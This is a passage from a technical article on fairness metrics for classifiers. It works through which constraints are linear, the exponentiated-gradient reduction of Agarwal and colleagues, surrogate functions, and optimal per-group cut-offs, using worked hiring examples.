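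These papers do not cover exactly the same metrics. Zeng and colleagues' weighted sum has no constant term, so it must equal 0 for a classifier that selects nobody. That classifier would be correct for 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, an accuracy gap of 0.30. Their definition therefore excludes the accuracy gap, although that gap is proper and both Agarwal and colleagues and Celis and colleagues include it. Kim and colleagues' classification covers only conditions on the eight counts, so it leaves out the comparison among degree-holders.

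Wang and colleagues' formula compares exactly two groups, while Agarwal and colleagues can handle any number by comparing each group's rate with the rate for everyone. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) extends the linear form to predictions with more than two possible values. This requires two inequalities for each combination of group and predicted value, so statistical parity for two groups and ten possible scores, as in COMPAS, takes 40 inequalities.

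### Sorting other metrics

To sort the remaining metrics, let N be the number of people in a group and M the number who are qualified. The data fix both, so TP and FP determine the other counts. The classifier rejects M − TP qualified people and N − M − FP unqualified ones. The values in the third column are for groups 0 and 1 of the hiring example.

| Metric | Value for each group | Example | Proper? | Reason |
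|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (N − M) | 0.16, 0.125 | Yes | The data fix the number of unqualified people |
| Equalized odds | TP / M and FP / (N − M) | 0.64, 0.75 and 0.16, 0.125 | Yes, as two gaps | Both denominators are fixed |
| Accuracy | (TP + N − M − FP) / N | 0.74, 0.85 | Yes | The denominator is the group size |
| Conditional statistical parity | Selected people with feature S / all people with feature S | – | Yes | The classifier does not affect who has the feature |
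| Average score of qualified people | Sum of their scores / M | – | Yes | M is fixed |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 0.20, 0.40 | No | It equals 1 − positive predictive value |
| False omission rate | (M − TP) / (N − TP − FP) | 0.30, 0.07 | No | The denominator is the number rejected |
| Negative predictive value | (N − M − FP) / (N − TP − FP) | 0.70, 0.93 | No | It equals 1 − false omission rate |
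| F1 score | 2TP / (M + TP + FP) | 0.71, 0.67 | No | The denominator includes the number selected |
| Four-fifths ratio | (TP + FP) / N, with one group's rate divided by the other's | 0.40, 0.25 | Not a difference | The rule rearranges to a linear constraint |
| Treatment equality | (M − TP) / FP | 2.25, 0.50 | No | The denominator is the number of false positives |
| Binned calibration error | Total mismatch between scores and outcomes, bin by bin / N | – | Outside the definition | N is fixed, but the numerator is not an expectation |

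A metric's name is a poor guide to whether it is proper. Zeng and colleagues call equality of false positive rates "predictive equality", which sounds like predictive parity but, unlike it, is proper.

Accuracy is also linear, though less obviously than the error rates, because it counts both correct selections and correct rejections. Celis and colleagues write it as the share of unqualified people, plus the share of qualified people times the true positive rate, minus the share of unqualified people times the false positive rate. The shares are constants and the two rates are linear, so the whole expression is linear. For group 0, accuracy is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.64 − 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.74.

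Any fixed weighted sum of linear rates is also linear. Kim and colleagues' list includes a relaxed form of equalized odds that compares a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates between groups. With both weights set to 1, the sums in the example are 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 and 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, a gap of 0.145.

Ordinary equalized odds does not fit Wang and colleagues' formula as a single metric, because it requires two rates to match across groups. Zeng and colleagues measure it by the larger of the two absolute gaps, which is 0.11 in the example. Keeping the larger gap below a limit is the same as keeping both below it, so the constraint becomes four linear inequalities, two for each gap.

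Conditional statistical parity is linear, but its weights depend on whether a person has the feature it conditions on. Zeng and colleagues call a measure "bilinear" only if its weights, within each group, are a linear function of η. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equality of false positive rates are bilinear, but conditional statistical parity generally is not, because two people in the same group with the same η can differ in the feature. Whether a measure is bilinear affects the form of the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint.

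In their balance condition for the positive class, Kleinberg and colleagues compare the average score of qualified people in each group. This metric is proper only if the average includes every qualified person, because averaging over only the true positives (people who are both qualified and selected) would put TP in the denominator.

People have good reason to care about some improper metrics. Celis and colleagues give the example of police stopping pedestrians suspected of carrying weapons. The share of stops that turn up a weapon is a positive predictive value, and its denominator is the number of people the police chose to stop. Their medical example is a model that predicts heart disease. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, so one might want equal false discovery rates for men and women. This is equivalent to predictive parity, because each group's false discovery rate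 is 1 minus its positive predictive value. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) uses the name "conditional use accuracy equality" for a stricter condition, which Kim and colleagues express as equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates, both of which are improper.

The F1 score, a common measure that combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value, has a denominator that is only partly fixed. In group 0 it is the number of qualified people plus the number selected, or 500 + 400 = 900. If the employer raised the cut-off so that the classifier selected 300 people, 270 of them qualified, the denominator would fall to 800 and the F1 score would fall from 0.71 to 0.675.

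### Ratios with a fixed limit

The four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the 80% rule mentioned earlier, requires every group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Dividing one selection rate by another puts the classifier in the denominator, so one might expect the rule to be as awkward as predictive parity. But multiplying both sides by the higher rate gives

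selection rate of group 1 − 0.8 × selection rate of group 0 ≥ 0,

when group 0 has the higher rate. Both selection rates are linear, so the left side is linear too. In the example it is 0.25 − 0.32 = −0.07. If the employer continued to select 400 people from group 0, it would have to select at least 320 from group 1.

Either group could have the higher rate, so we also add the inequality with the groups swapped. Celis and colleagues show that the same step works for any linear rate, any required ratio and any number of groups, with p groups needing p(p − 1) inequalities. Alghamdi and colleagues instead limit the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate. In the example, these ratios are 0.40/0.325 = 1.23 and 0.25/0.325 = 0.77. A limit on how far they may be from 1 also rearranges to linear inequalities.

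The rearrangement works only because the required ratio is a constant. A training method that used the ratio itself as a penalty term would still have a selection rate in the denominator. For positive predictive values, even a fixed limit does not help. Requiring group 1's value to be at least 0.8 times group 0's leads to

TP₁ × (TP₀ + FP₀) ≥ 0.8 × TP₀ × (TP₁ + FP₁),

where each side multiplies numbers that both depend on the classifier.

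Limits on the difference between selection rates and limits on their ratio are both linear, but they are not interchangeable. Selection rates of 0.04 and 0.02 differ by only 0.02 but violate the four-fifths rule, while rates of 0.90 and 0.75 satisfy it despite differing by 0.15.

### Treatment equality

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* defines treatment equality as an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives in both groups. In the hiring example, a false negative is a qualified person who is rejected, and a false positive is an unqualified person who is selected. The ratio shows which error a classifier makes more often. In the COMPAS data, it was 532/805 = 0.66 for black defendants and 461/349 = 1.32 for white defendants. The tool overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it for black defendants, and the reverse was true for white defendants.

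Treatment equality does not fit the linear form of Agarwal and colleagues, although they list it, without a derivation, among the definitions that do. It requires that FN₀/FP₀ = FN₁/FP₁, where FN is the number of false negatives. Multiplying out gives FN₀ × FP₁ = FN₁ × FP₀, and each factor depends on the classifier, as in predictive parity.

Treatment equality also fails Agarwal and colleagues' test for conditioning events. The groups have equal ratios of false negatives to false positives exactly when false negatives make up the same share of each group's mistakes. In the example, these shares are 180/260 = 0.69 and 50/150 = 0.33. The share is the conditional probability P(Y=1 | Ŷ≠Y, A=a). It lies between 0 and 1, as Wang and colleagues require, whereas the original ratio is 2.25 in group 0. The share is a group-based metric but not a proper one, because whether a prediction is wrong depends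 on the classifier.

If two classifiers satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does any random mixture of them, because the averages in the constraints mix in the same proportions. The table shows two possible classifiers for the applicants in the example, both of which satisfy treatment equality.

| Classifier | Group 0: false negatives, false positives | Ratio | Group 1: false negatives, false positives | Ratio |
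|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100, 100 | 1 | 50, 50 | 1 |
| Strict | 400, 100 | 4 | 40, 10 | 4 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 250, 100 | 2.5 | 45, 30 | 1.5 |

The mixture violates treatment equality, so no set of linear constraints is equivalent to treatment equality for randomised classifiers. This matters for Agarwal and colleagues' method, which searches over such mixtures. Their claim would be correct for a version that fixed the ratio of false negatives to false positives in advance. For example, requiring two false negatives for every false positive in each group gives the linear constraint FN − 2FP = 0.

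### Calibration with fixed and variable scores

Setting a value in advance also explains why Kim and colleagues class calibration within groups as linear, while Agarwal and colleagues say calibration cannot fit a linear form. Kim and colleagues consider a classifier with only two scores, v₁ for the people it selects and v₀ for those it rejects, and treat both as constants. Calibration then requires that TP = v₁ × (TP + FP) and FN = v₀ × (number rejected).

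Suppose v₁ = 0.8 and v₀ = 0.3. In group 0 of the example, both equations hold, because 320 = 0.8 × 400 and 180 = 0.3 × 600. In group 1, the classifier selects 250 people, so 200 would have to be qualified, but only 150 are. The equations are linear because 0.8 and 0.3 do not change with the classifier. Predictive parity requires the two groups to have the same positive predictive value but does not fix that value, which is why the products appear.

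When a model produces many different scores, a common way to measure calibration is to sort people into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each bin's error is the absolute difference between the share of people in the bin who are qualified and the average score in the bin. The binned calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by the number of people in each bin.

The share of qualified people in a bin and the average score both have the number of people in the bin as their denominator, and this number depends on the model. Weighting the bin by the same number cancels it, leaving the absolute difference between the number of qualified people and the sum of the scores. The metric is the sum of these differences over all bins, divided by the size of the group, which is fixed.

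Suppose a group has 20 members. Ten have a score of 0.7, and eight of these are qualified. The other ten have a score of 0.1, and none is qualified. The differences between the actual and expected numbers of qualified members are |8 − 7| = 1 and |0 − 1| = 1, so the error is 2/20 = 0.10. Without the absolute values, the differences would cancel and the error would be zero.

The binned calibration error has a fixed denominator, but it is not proper in Wang and colleagues' sense, because a sum of absolute values of expectations is not itself an expectation. It is also not linear in the scores. For example, if half the people in a group are qualified, a model that gives everybody a score of 0.5 has an error of zero, and so does a model that gives 1 to every qualified person and 0 to everyone else. Averaging the two models' scores gives 0.75 to the qualified people and 0.25 to the others. Everyone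 with a score of 0.75 is qualified and nobody with a score of 0.25 is, so the error is 0.25, whereas a linear measure would have stayed at zero.

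## Training a classifier under a proper constraint

As with treatment equality, mixing two classifiers that satisfy predictive parity can produce one that does not. The table shows two such classifiers for the 1,000 applicants in each group, and a mixture that uses each half the time.

| Classifier | Group 0: selected (qualified) | Group 1: selected (qualified) | Positive predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
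| Narrow | 100 (80) | 200 (160) | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Wide | 500 (250) | 300 (150) | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 300 (165) | 250 (155) | 0.55 and 0.62 |

The mixture breaks predictive parity because its positive predictive value is an average of the two classifiers' values, weighted by the number of people each selects. The wide classifier makes 500 of every 600 selections in group 0 but only 300 of every 500 in group 1, so it pulls the mixture's value most of the way down to 0.50 in group 0 and less far in group 1. Parity would hold if the wide classifier had the same share of the selections in both groups, or if both classifiers had the same positive predictive value.

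The other two metrics behave differently. Here are the signed gaps, group 1 minus group 0:

| Gap in | Narrow | Wide | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| True positive rate | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.445 |
| Positive predictive value | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the first two rows, the mixture's gap is the average of the two classifiers' gaps, because both classifiers have the same denominators. Absolute gaps don't always average this way (0.10 and 0.20 become 0.05), but the mixture's absolute gap never exceeds the average of the other two.

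A set is convex if it contains all mixtures of its members. The classifiers that keep a proper metric within a limit therefore form a convex set if the metric's numerators are linear in the classifier's outputs. The classifiers that satisfy predictive parity do not always form a convex set.

Convexity makes the best classifier much easier to find. The error rate is also linear in the classifier's outputs, so if a permitted classifier is not the best one, mixing in a little of a better permitted classifier lowers the error without breaking the constraint. Every local minimum of the error is therefore a global minimum. Under predictive parity, mixing even a little of the wide classifier into the narrow one breaks the constraint.

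### Fair classification as a game

Agarwal and colleagues use this convexity to turn fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems, which is why they call their method a reduction. For statistical parity, the constraints limit how far each group's selection rate may be above or below the overall rate, so two groups give four inequalities. In the hiring example, group 0's rate is 0.075 above the overall rate and group 1's is 0.075 below it. With a limit of 0.05, the classifier breaks two of the four inequalities, each by 0.025.

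The method searches over random mixtures of classifiers from some family, such as decision trees. For a mixture Q, let v_k(Q) be the amount by which it exceeds the limit in constraint k, which is negative if there is room to spare. Each constraint has a penalty λ_k of at least zero, and the Lagrangian is the error rate plus all the penalties:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + λ₁v₁(Q) + λ₂v₂(Q) + …

For the example classifier, a penalty of 2 on each of the broken constraints and 0 on the others gives 0.205 + 2 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.025 = 0.305.

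This resembles training with a penalty term, except that nobody has to choose the coefficients in advance. The method sets up a game in which a learner chooses the mixture Q to make L small, and an opponent sets the penalties λ to make L large, subject to a total budget B. The opponent does best by putting the whole budget on the worst violation if Q breaks a constraint, and can do no better than setting all penalties to zero if Q meets them all. With a large enough budget, the learner's best strategy is therefore close to the most accurate mixture that meets the constraints. The game is guaranteed to have an equilibrium because L is linear in Q and in λ.

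To find the equilibrium, the method plays the game repeatedly. Each constraint has a running total θ_k that starts at zero. Every round has three steps:

1. Compute the penalties from the totals, using λ_k = B exp(θ_k) / (1 + the sum of exp(θ_j) over all constraints). The 1 in the denominator allows part of the budget to go unspent.
2. Work out what it costs to select and to reject each person under these penalties, and train a classifier that minimises the total cost.
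3. Measure how far the new classifier exceeds each limit, multiply by a step size, and add the result to the totals.

As long as a constraint is violated, its total keeps growing. Because of the exponential, steady growth in the total repeatedly multiplies the constraint's weight relative to the others. This update rule is called exponentiated gradient.

With a budget of 2, a step size of 2 and a limit of 0.05, all four penalties in the first round are 2/5 = 0.4. The penalties for being too high and too low cancel, so the learner trains an ordinary classifier with no fairness requirement. If this is the classifier in the hiring example, the two broken constraints have v = 0.025 and the other two have v = −0.125. The totals become 0.05 and −0.25, and the new penalties are about 0.45 and 0.33.

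In group 0, the penalty for a selection rate that is too high is now 0.12 larger than the penalty for one that is too low, and in group 1 the reverse is true. The method divides this difference by the group's share of the data, here 0.5, to get a penalty per person. Selecting anyone from group 0 now adds 0.23 to the total penalty and selecting anyone from group 1 subtracts 0.23, while each mistake still adds 1.

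| Applicant | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group 0 | 0.23 | 1 | Select | 0.77 |
| Unqualified, group 0 | 1.23 | 0 | Reject | 1.23 |
| Qualified, group 1 | −0.23 | 1 | Select | 1.23 |
| Unqualified, group 1 | 0.77 | 0 | Reject | 0.77 |

The last two columns express the same problem in a form that standard software accepts. The target is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. If the surcharge grew to 1.5, rejecting a qualified applicant from group 0 would have a lower cost than selecting them, so the target would change to "reject" with a weight of 0.5.

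Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can do the second step, with no changes for fairness. Computing the costs requires each person's group during training, but the finished classifier need not use it. The game stops when neither player could improve their result by more than a chosen amount ν. The output is a mixture that weights the classifiers from all rounds equally.

### Where the proof needs fixed denominators

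The convergence proof depends on an identity in the appendix, that the conditional average for a mixture of classifiers is the weighted average of their individual conditional averages. Agarwal and colleagues justify this by noting that the conditioning event, such as belonging to a group, is independent of the choice of classifier.

The identity matters because standard results about repeated games cover only the individual rounds, whereas the output is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. The proof therefore replaces the value of L for the mixture with the average of its values for the separate classifiers. This replacement would fail with predictive parity, because the narrow and wide classifiers each have a gap of zero, so their average gap is zero, but their mixture has a gap of 0.07. The final output could then break the constraint even if every classifier the learner produced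 met it.

Computing the costs also requires fixed events. The surcharge of 0.23 came from dividing by group 0's share of the data, which is known before training starts. For predictive parity, the divisor would be the share of the data that the classifier selects from the group. That share is unknown until training ends, and the cost of selecting one applicant would depend on the decisions about all the others.

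### The guarantee and its price

If some mixture meets all the constraints on the training data, the output's error rate on that data is at most 2ν above that of the best such mixture, and the output exceeds no limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.05 and the budget of 2 used above, the second bound is 0.55, which is too loose to be useful. A budget of 100 lowers it to 0.011, but the number of rounds the method may need grows with the square of the budget. For statistical parity with two groups, that number is at most 16B² ln 5/ν², or about 103 million rounds for B = 100. Extra groups add little, as ten would not quite double the figure. These are worst-case bounds, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical run takes.

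The result also extends to new data from the same population. For most families of classifiers, the additional error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. For the fairness constraints, it depends on the number of examples in each conditioning event. Statistical parity is therefore least certain for the smallest group, and equal opportunity for the group with the fewest qualified people.

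The proof assumes that the learner finds the classifier in the family with the smallest weighted number of mistakes in every round, which is hard to do in practice. Logistic regression, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiments, minimises a smooth loss instead, so it may miss that classifier.

Another version of the method produces a single classifier with no random draws. With two groups and statistical parity, the increase in penalty for one group determines the decrease for the other, so it is enough to try a range of increases, train one classifier for each and keep the best. The computation this grid search needs grows quickly with the number of groups, because four groups already require a grid with three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds.

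### Experiments from 2018 to 2026

The original experiments used four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people each, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results, and occupations from the Dutch census. Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest, for limits between 0.001 and 0.1. They compared the reduction with three older methods: reweighting the training examples, relabelling those near the cut-off, and adjusting a finished classifier as Hardt and colleagues had proposed.

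The reduction matched or beat all three, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left a substantial gap, and relabelling was often worse than another method on both accuracy and fairness. Adjusting the finished classifier removed the gap but sometimes led to more errors than the reduction. On most of the datasets, the methods could shrink the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census data, where the relative increase in errors was largest.

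The reduction has since become a standard tool. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods in two fairness libraries, Fairlearn and AIF360.

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extended it to predictions with more than two possible values. Their version of statistical parity requires each class to be predicted at the same rate in every group, so it doesn't need a favourable class. With two groups, this takes four inequalities per class. The conditioning events still depend only on the group and the true label, so the convergence argument still holds. The argument also allows for a learner whose loss is within a fixed amount of the minimum, and this amount is added to the final error.

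In each round, every training example now has one weight per class. The weights start at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others. The fairness penalties then shift these weights, and the class with the highest weight becomes the target. The method can also impose statistical parity and equalized odds together. Because the two conflict when base rates differ, in practice the combined version reduces both gaps rather than eliminating them.

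Boubekraoui and colleagues tested three versions (statistical parity, equalized odds and both together) on seven datasets with three or more classes, with logistic regression as the learner and tenfold cross-validation. They report that unfairness fell by up to 92%. They also compared the methods on pairs of measures, one for accuracy and one for fairness. In 90.5% of these comparisons, at least one version beat plain logistic regression on one measure and was no worse on the other. Accuracy fell mainly on the two datasets with the most classes. A rival method that resamples the training data did better when the learner was a random forest.

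On the Adult income data, one of three datasets with two classes, the original reduction with a statistical parity constraint made equal opportunity worse than plain logistic regression did. The combined constraint reduced all the measured gaps on all three datasets, though usually by less than a constraint aimed at one metric.

Fairness constraints are harder to meet when groups are small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares methods on groups defined by several attributes at once, such as sex, race and age. Its version of the Adult data has 228 such groups, with an average of 20 training examples each, about five of them positive. The target was to halve the part of the equal opportunity gaps that sampling noise cannot explain. Exponentiated gradient missed this target at every setting on three of the five datasets. The methods did not all use the same underlying model, so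 the comparison isn't entirely like for like. Still, the result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees little for equal opportunity when a group has five positive examples.

### Averaging decisions and averaging parameters

A constraint that is linear in a classifier's outputs can still be difficult to handle in terms of the model's parameters, because the permitted classifiers form a convex set but the permitted parameter values may not. Suppose the only parameter is a cut-off on a test. All applicants score between 50 and 80, and half of group 0 but only a fifth of group 1 score above 65. Cut-offs of 40 and 90 both satisfy statistical parity, since the first selects everyone and the second selects no one. The cut-off halfway between them, 65, violates it, with selection rates of 0.50 and 0.20. Choosing between the first two classifiers at random, with equal probability, selects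 half of each group and so satisfies statistical parity.

A neural network has the same problem with millions of parameters. Gradient descent moves through the space of parameters, so the argument that training cannot get stuck no longer applies, and there may be no penalty coefficient that produces the desired gap. The reduction avoids both problems by mixing whole classifiers, but it has to train a new one in every round and keep them all.

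### When scores stand in for decisions

Gradient descent also has to replace headcounts, which have no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation called a surrogate. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate-fairness gap as the difference in selection rates between the groups minus the same difference calculated from the surrogate. The gap is large in these three small cases.

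| Surrogate | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap in surrogate | Gap in selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above the cut-off | Nine people at −1, one at 9 | Five at −1, five at 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Probability, cut-off 0.5 | Everyone at 0.51 | Everyone at 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Probability, cut-off 0.5 | Everyone at 0.95 | Everyone at 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |

The surrogate in the first row is popular because it gives a convex problem when the score is a weighted sum of features. For this reason, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) penalise differences in the groups' average scores in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*. They warn that equal averages do not imply equal selection rates, and that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in the decisions. Another common approach limits the covariance between score and group, but with two groups this covariance is just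 the difference in average scores multiplied by a constant.

A few extreme scores can dominate such an average, as the score of 9 does in the table. Yao and colleagues examined classifiers on real data and found that 7.6% of the people in the Adult dataset and 5.1% in COMPAS had scores unusually far from the cut-off, almost all of them on the positive side.

Probabilities cannot be extreme in this way, but the second and third rows show that they can still mislead in either direction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the discrepancy can come arbitrarily close to 1 and that multiplying the surrogate by a constant cannot fix it. For neural networks, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) offers guarantees for fairness conditions on expected values, but describes conditions on the share of people above a cut-off as nonconvex. *Benchmarking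 Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead constrains the groups' average losses. Losses have slopes, but groups with equal losses can have quite different selection rates.

In practice, the size of the discrepancy depends on the surrogate. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) trained models on the Adult data and law school data, requiring a minimum ratio between the two groups' selection rates. Their first surrogate was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, applied to the score minus the cut-off. The surrogate met the required ratio, but the models' actual decisions fell far short of it.

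A sigmoid surrogate can understate the gap between two groups' selection rates. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, the sigmoid's input is never more than 0.5 from zero, so its output stays between 0.38 and 0.62. Suppose the model gives everyone a score of 0 or 1 and selects 20% of one group and 80% of the other. The surrogate rates are then 0.43 and 0.57, a ratio of 0.74, while the true ratio is 0.25.

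Khatti and colleagues multiplied the sigmoid's input by 50, which makes the curve almost a step, and found that the required and actual ratios then matched closely. Surrogates can also be too strict. In one run on the law school data, the surrogate was exactly at the limit for a second fairness requirement, while the decisions satisfied it by a margin of 0.17.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measures how much a poor surrogate reduces accuracy. Its method uses a steep sigmoid around the cut-off. One experiment replaced the sigmoid with raw probabilities and changed nothing else. On the Adult data, at the same level of fairness in the decisions, the log loss (a standard loss for predicted probabilities) rose by about 0.14. The full method could halve the unfairness with a log loss of 0.38.

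The discrepancy is easy to bound when the surrogate is nearly a step function. If everyone's surrogate value is within γ of their actual decision, 0 or 1, then each group's surrogate rate is within γ of its selection rate, so a surrogate gap of at most ε means an actual gap of at most ε + 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a bound of ε + γ, which is slightly too low. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a surrogate value of 0.9, while in group 0 eight people out of nine have a value of 1 and the ninth has 0.1. Every value is within γ = 0.1 of the decision, and both groups average 0.9, so ε = 0. But the selection rates are 1 and 8/9, a gap of about 0.11.

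A steeper curve shrinks γ, but it also leaves almost no slope away from the cut-off, and training needs that slope. For a score 0.3 above the cut-off, the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of about 0.24, but multiplying the input by 50 reduces it to about 0.000015. Only people with scores very close to the cut-off then affect the gradient. Yao and colleagues warn that too steep a curve makes training harder for this reason, although Khatti and colleagues had no such trouble with a factor of 50.

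The reduction uses no surrogate in its constraints because it measures violations on the decisions themselves. Cotter and colleagues apply the same idea to gradient descent, using smooth surrogates to update the model's parameters and the original constraints to set the penalties. However, Defrance and colleagues note that methods that target decisions do worse on scores than methods designed for scores, which matters if people end up using the scores.

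## The most accurate classifier under a proper constraint

A fairness constraint can reduce accuracy because training optimises poorly under it or because it rules out the most accurate classifier. To isolate the second effect, suppose the employer knows η, the true probability of being qualified, for every applicant, and may use the applicant's group. The most accurate classifier that satisfies statistical parity or equal opportunity then sets a cut-off for each group and selects everyone whose η is above their group's cut-off.

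### Deriving the cut-offs

Without a constraint, both cut-offs are 1/2. To add a constraint, recall that the error rate is a constant plus the population average of f(1 − 2η), and that the signed gap, group 1's rate minus group 0's, is the average of f × w, where w is the person's weight in the metric. For any number λ,

error + λ × gap = constant + average of f × (1 − 2η + λw).

Each person contributes a separate term, so the total is smallest when the classifier selects exactly the people whose bracket is negative, that is, those with η > 1/2 + λw/2.

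For statistical parity, w is 1/P(A=1) in group 1 and −1/P(A=0) in group 0, which gives these cut-offs:

- Group 1: 1/2 + λ/(2·P(A=1))
- Group 0: 1/2 − λ/(2·P(A=0))

For equal opportunity, w contains η, so η appears on both sides of the inequality. In group 1 it reads η > 1/2 + λη/(2·P(A=1, Y=1)). Collecting the terms in η gives:

- Group 1: 1/(2 − λ/P(A=1, Y=1))
- Group 0: 1/(2 + λ/P(A=0, Y=1))

A positive λ raises the cut-off for group 1 and lowers it for group 0, and a negative λ does the reverse.

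This rule minimises the error plus λ times the gap, but the employer wants the classifier with the lowest error among those whose gap is within a limit. The rule is that classifier if λ is chosen so that the rule's gap is exactly at the limit. Suppose λ is negative and the rule's gap is −0.05, the lowest the employer allows. Any other permitted classifier has a gap of −0.05 or higher, so λ times its gap is no larger than for our rule. If it also had a lower error, its total would be lower than our rule's, which is impossible because our rule has the lowest total.

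### A worked case

A new pool has 1,000 applicants per group. In group 0, η is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and in group 1 it is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so the base rates are 0.60 and 0.40. With both cut-offs at 0.5, the employer selects 625 people from group 0 and 375 from group 1, a gap of −0.25 in selection rates, and can expect 575 mistakes among the 2,000 decisions.

Each group is half of the pool, so the cut-offs for statistical parity are 1/2 + λ in group 1 and 1/2 − λ in group 0. With λ = −0.1 they are 0.4 and 0.6, and the employer selects 500 people from each group. The expected number of mistakes rises to 600, so accuracy falls from 71.25% to 70%.

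The 25 extra mistakes come from 250 changed decisions. The employer now rejects 125 people in group 0 with η between 0.5 and 0.6, and selects 125 people in group 1 with η between 0.4 and 0.5. These people had η closest to 0.5, so each changed decision adds only 0.1 expected mistakes on average.

Other pairs of cut-offs, such as 0.7 and 0.5, also give parity. With that pair, the employer selects 375 people from each group, but this adds 50 mistakes instead of 25. All of the adjustment falls on group 0, where rejecting the last person, who has η = 0.7, adds 0.4 expected mistakes. With cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4, the last change adds 0.2 in either group. The two amounts are equal because the formula uses the same λ in both cut-offs.

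The size of λ is the increase in the error rate per unit reduction in the gap. λ plays the same role as the penalties in Agarwal and colleagues' game, except that a single signed number replaces separate penalties for a gap that is too high and one that is too low. Near exact parity, where λ = −0.1, shrinking the gap by another 0.01 raises the error rate by about 0.001, or two mistakes in 2,000 decisions. From the unconstrained rule, where λ = 0, the first reduction of 0.01 adds only 0.04 mistakes.

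| Size of gap allowed | λ | Cut-off, group 0 | Cut-off, group 1 | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 575 |
| 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 576 |
| 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 579 |
| 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 584 |
| 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 591 |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 600 |

Each step narrows the gap by 0.05, but the steps add 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 mistakes. An employer who accepts a gap of 0.10 gets 60% of the full reduction with 36% of the extra mistakes.

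Equal opportunity leads to different cut-offs for the same applicants:

| Constraint | Cut-offs, groups 0 and 1 | Selection rates | True positive rates | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.63 and 0.38 | 0.78 and 0.61 | 575 |
| Statistical parity | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.75 | 600 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.56 and 0.43 | 0.55 and 0.46 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 586 |

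Here λ is about −0.066. The cut-off moves slightly further in group 1 than in group 0 because group 1 has fewer qualified people and therefore larger weights. By the standard of equal opportunity, statistical parity overcorrects, since it gives qualified people in group 1 a better chance of selection than qualified people in group 0.

The cut-offs also depend on group size. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the applicants, with the same spread of η in each group, the cut-offs for exact statistical parity would be 0.52 for group 0 and 0.32 for group 1. Moving a cut-off changes the selection rate of a small group as much as that of a large one but affects fewer people, so the adjustment that loses the least accuracy mostly moves the small group's cut-off.

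### The general result

Zeng and colleagues prove that the cut-off 1/2 + λw/2 is optimal for any linear disparity measure, meaning any gap that is a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs. They assume that η and the weights vary continuously, so that nobody falls exactly on a cut-off. Their proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma shows that the test that detects a real effect most often, while keeping false alarms below a set rate, compares a ratio of probabilities with a cut-off. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both linear in the decision to raise the alarm. In fair classification, accuracy replaces the detection rate and the gap replaces the false-alarm rate.

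If the measure is also bilinear, meaning that w = sη + b with s and b constant within a group, the optimal rule has a single cut-off per group, equal to (1 + λb)/(2 − λs). This formula applies to statistical parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. (A corollary in the paper omits the 2 in the denominator for statistical parity, but the theorem behind it gives the formula above.) A linear measure that is not bilinear can need several cut-offs within one group. For example, if the employer compares selection rates only among applicants with a degree, applicants without one have a weight of zero and keep the cut-off of 1/2.

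The remaining step is to find λ. As λ moves away from zero in the right direction, the gap never grows and the error never falls. The best choice is therefore the λ closest to zero that brings the gap within the limit, and repeatedly halving an interval will find it.

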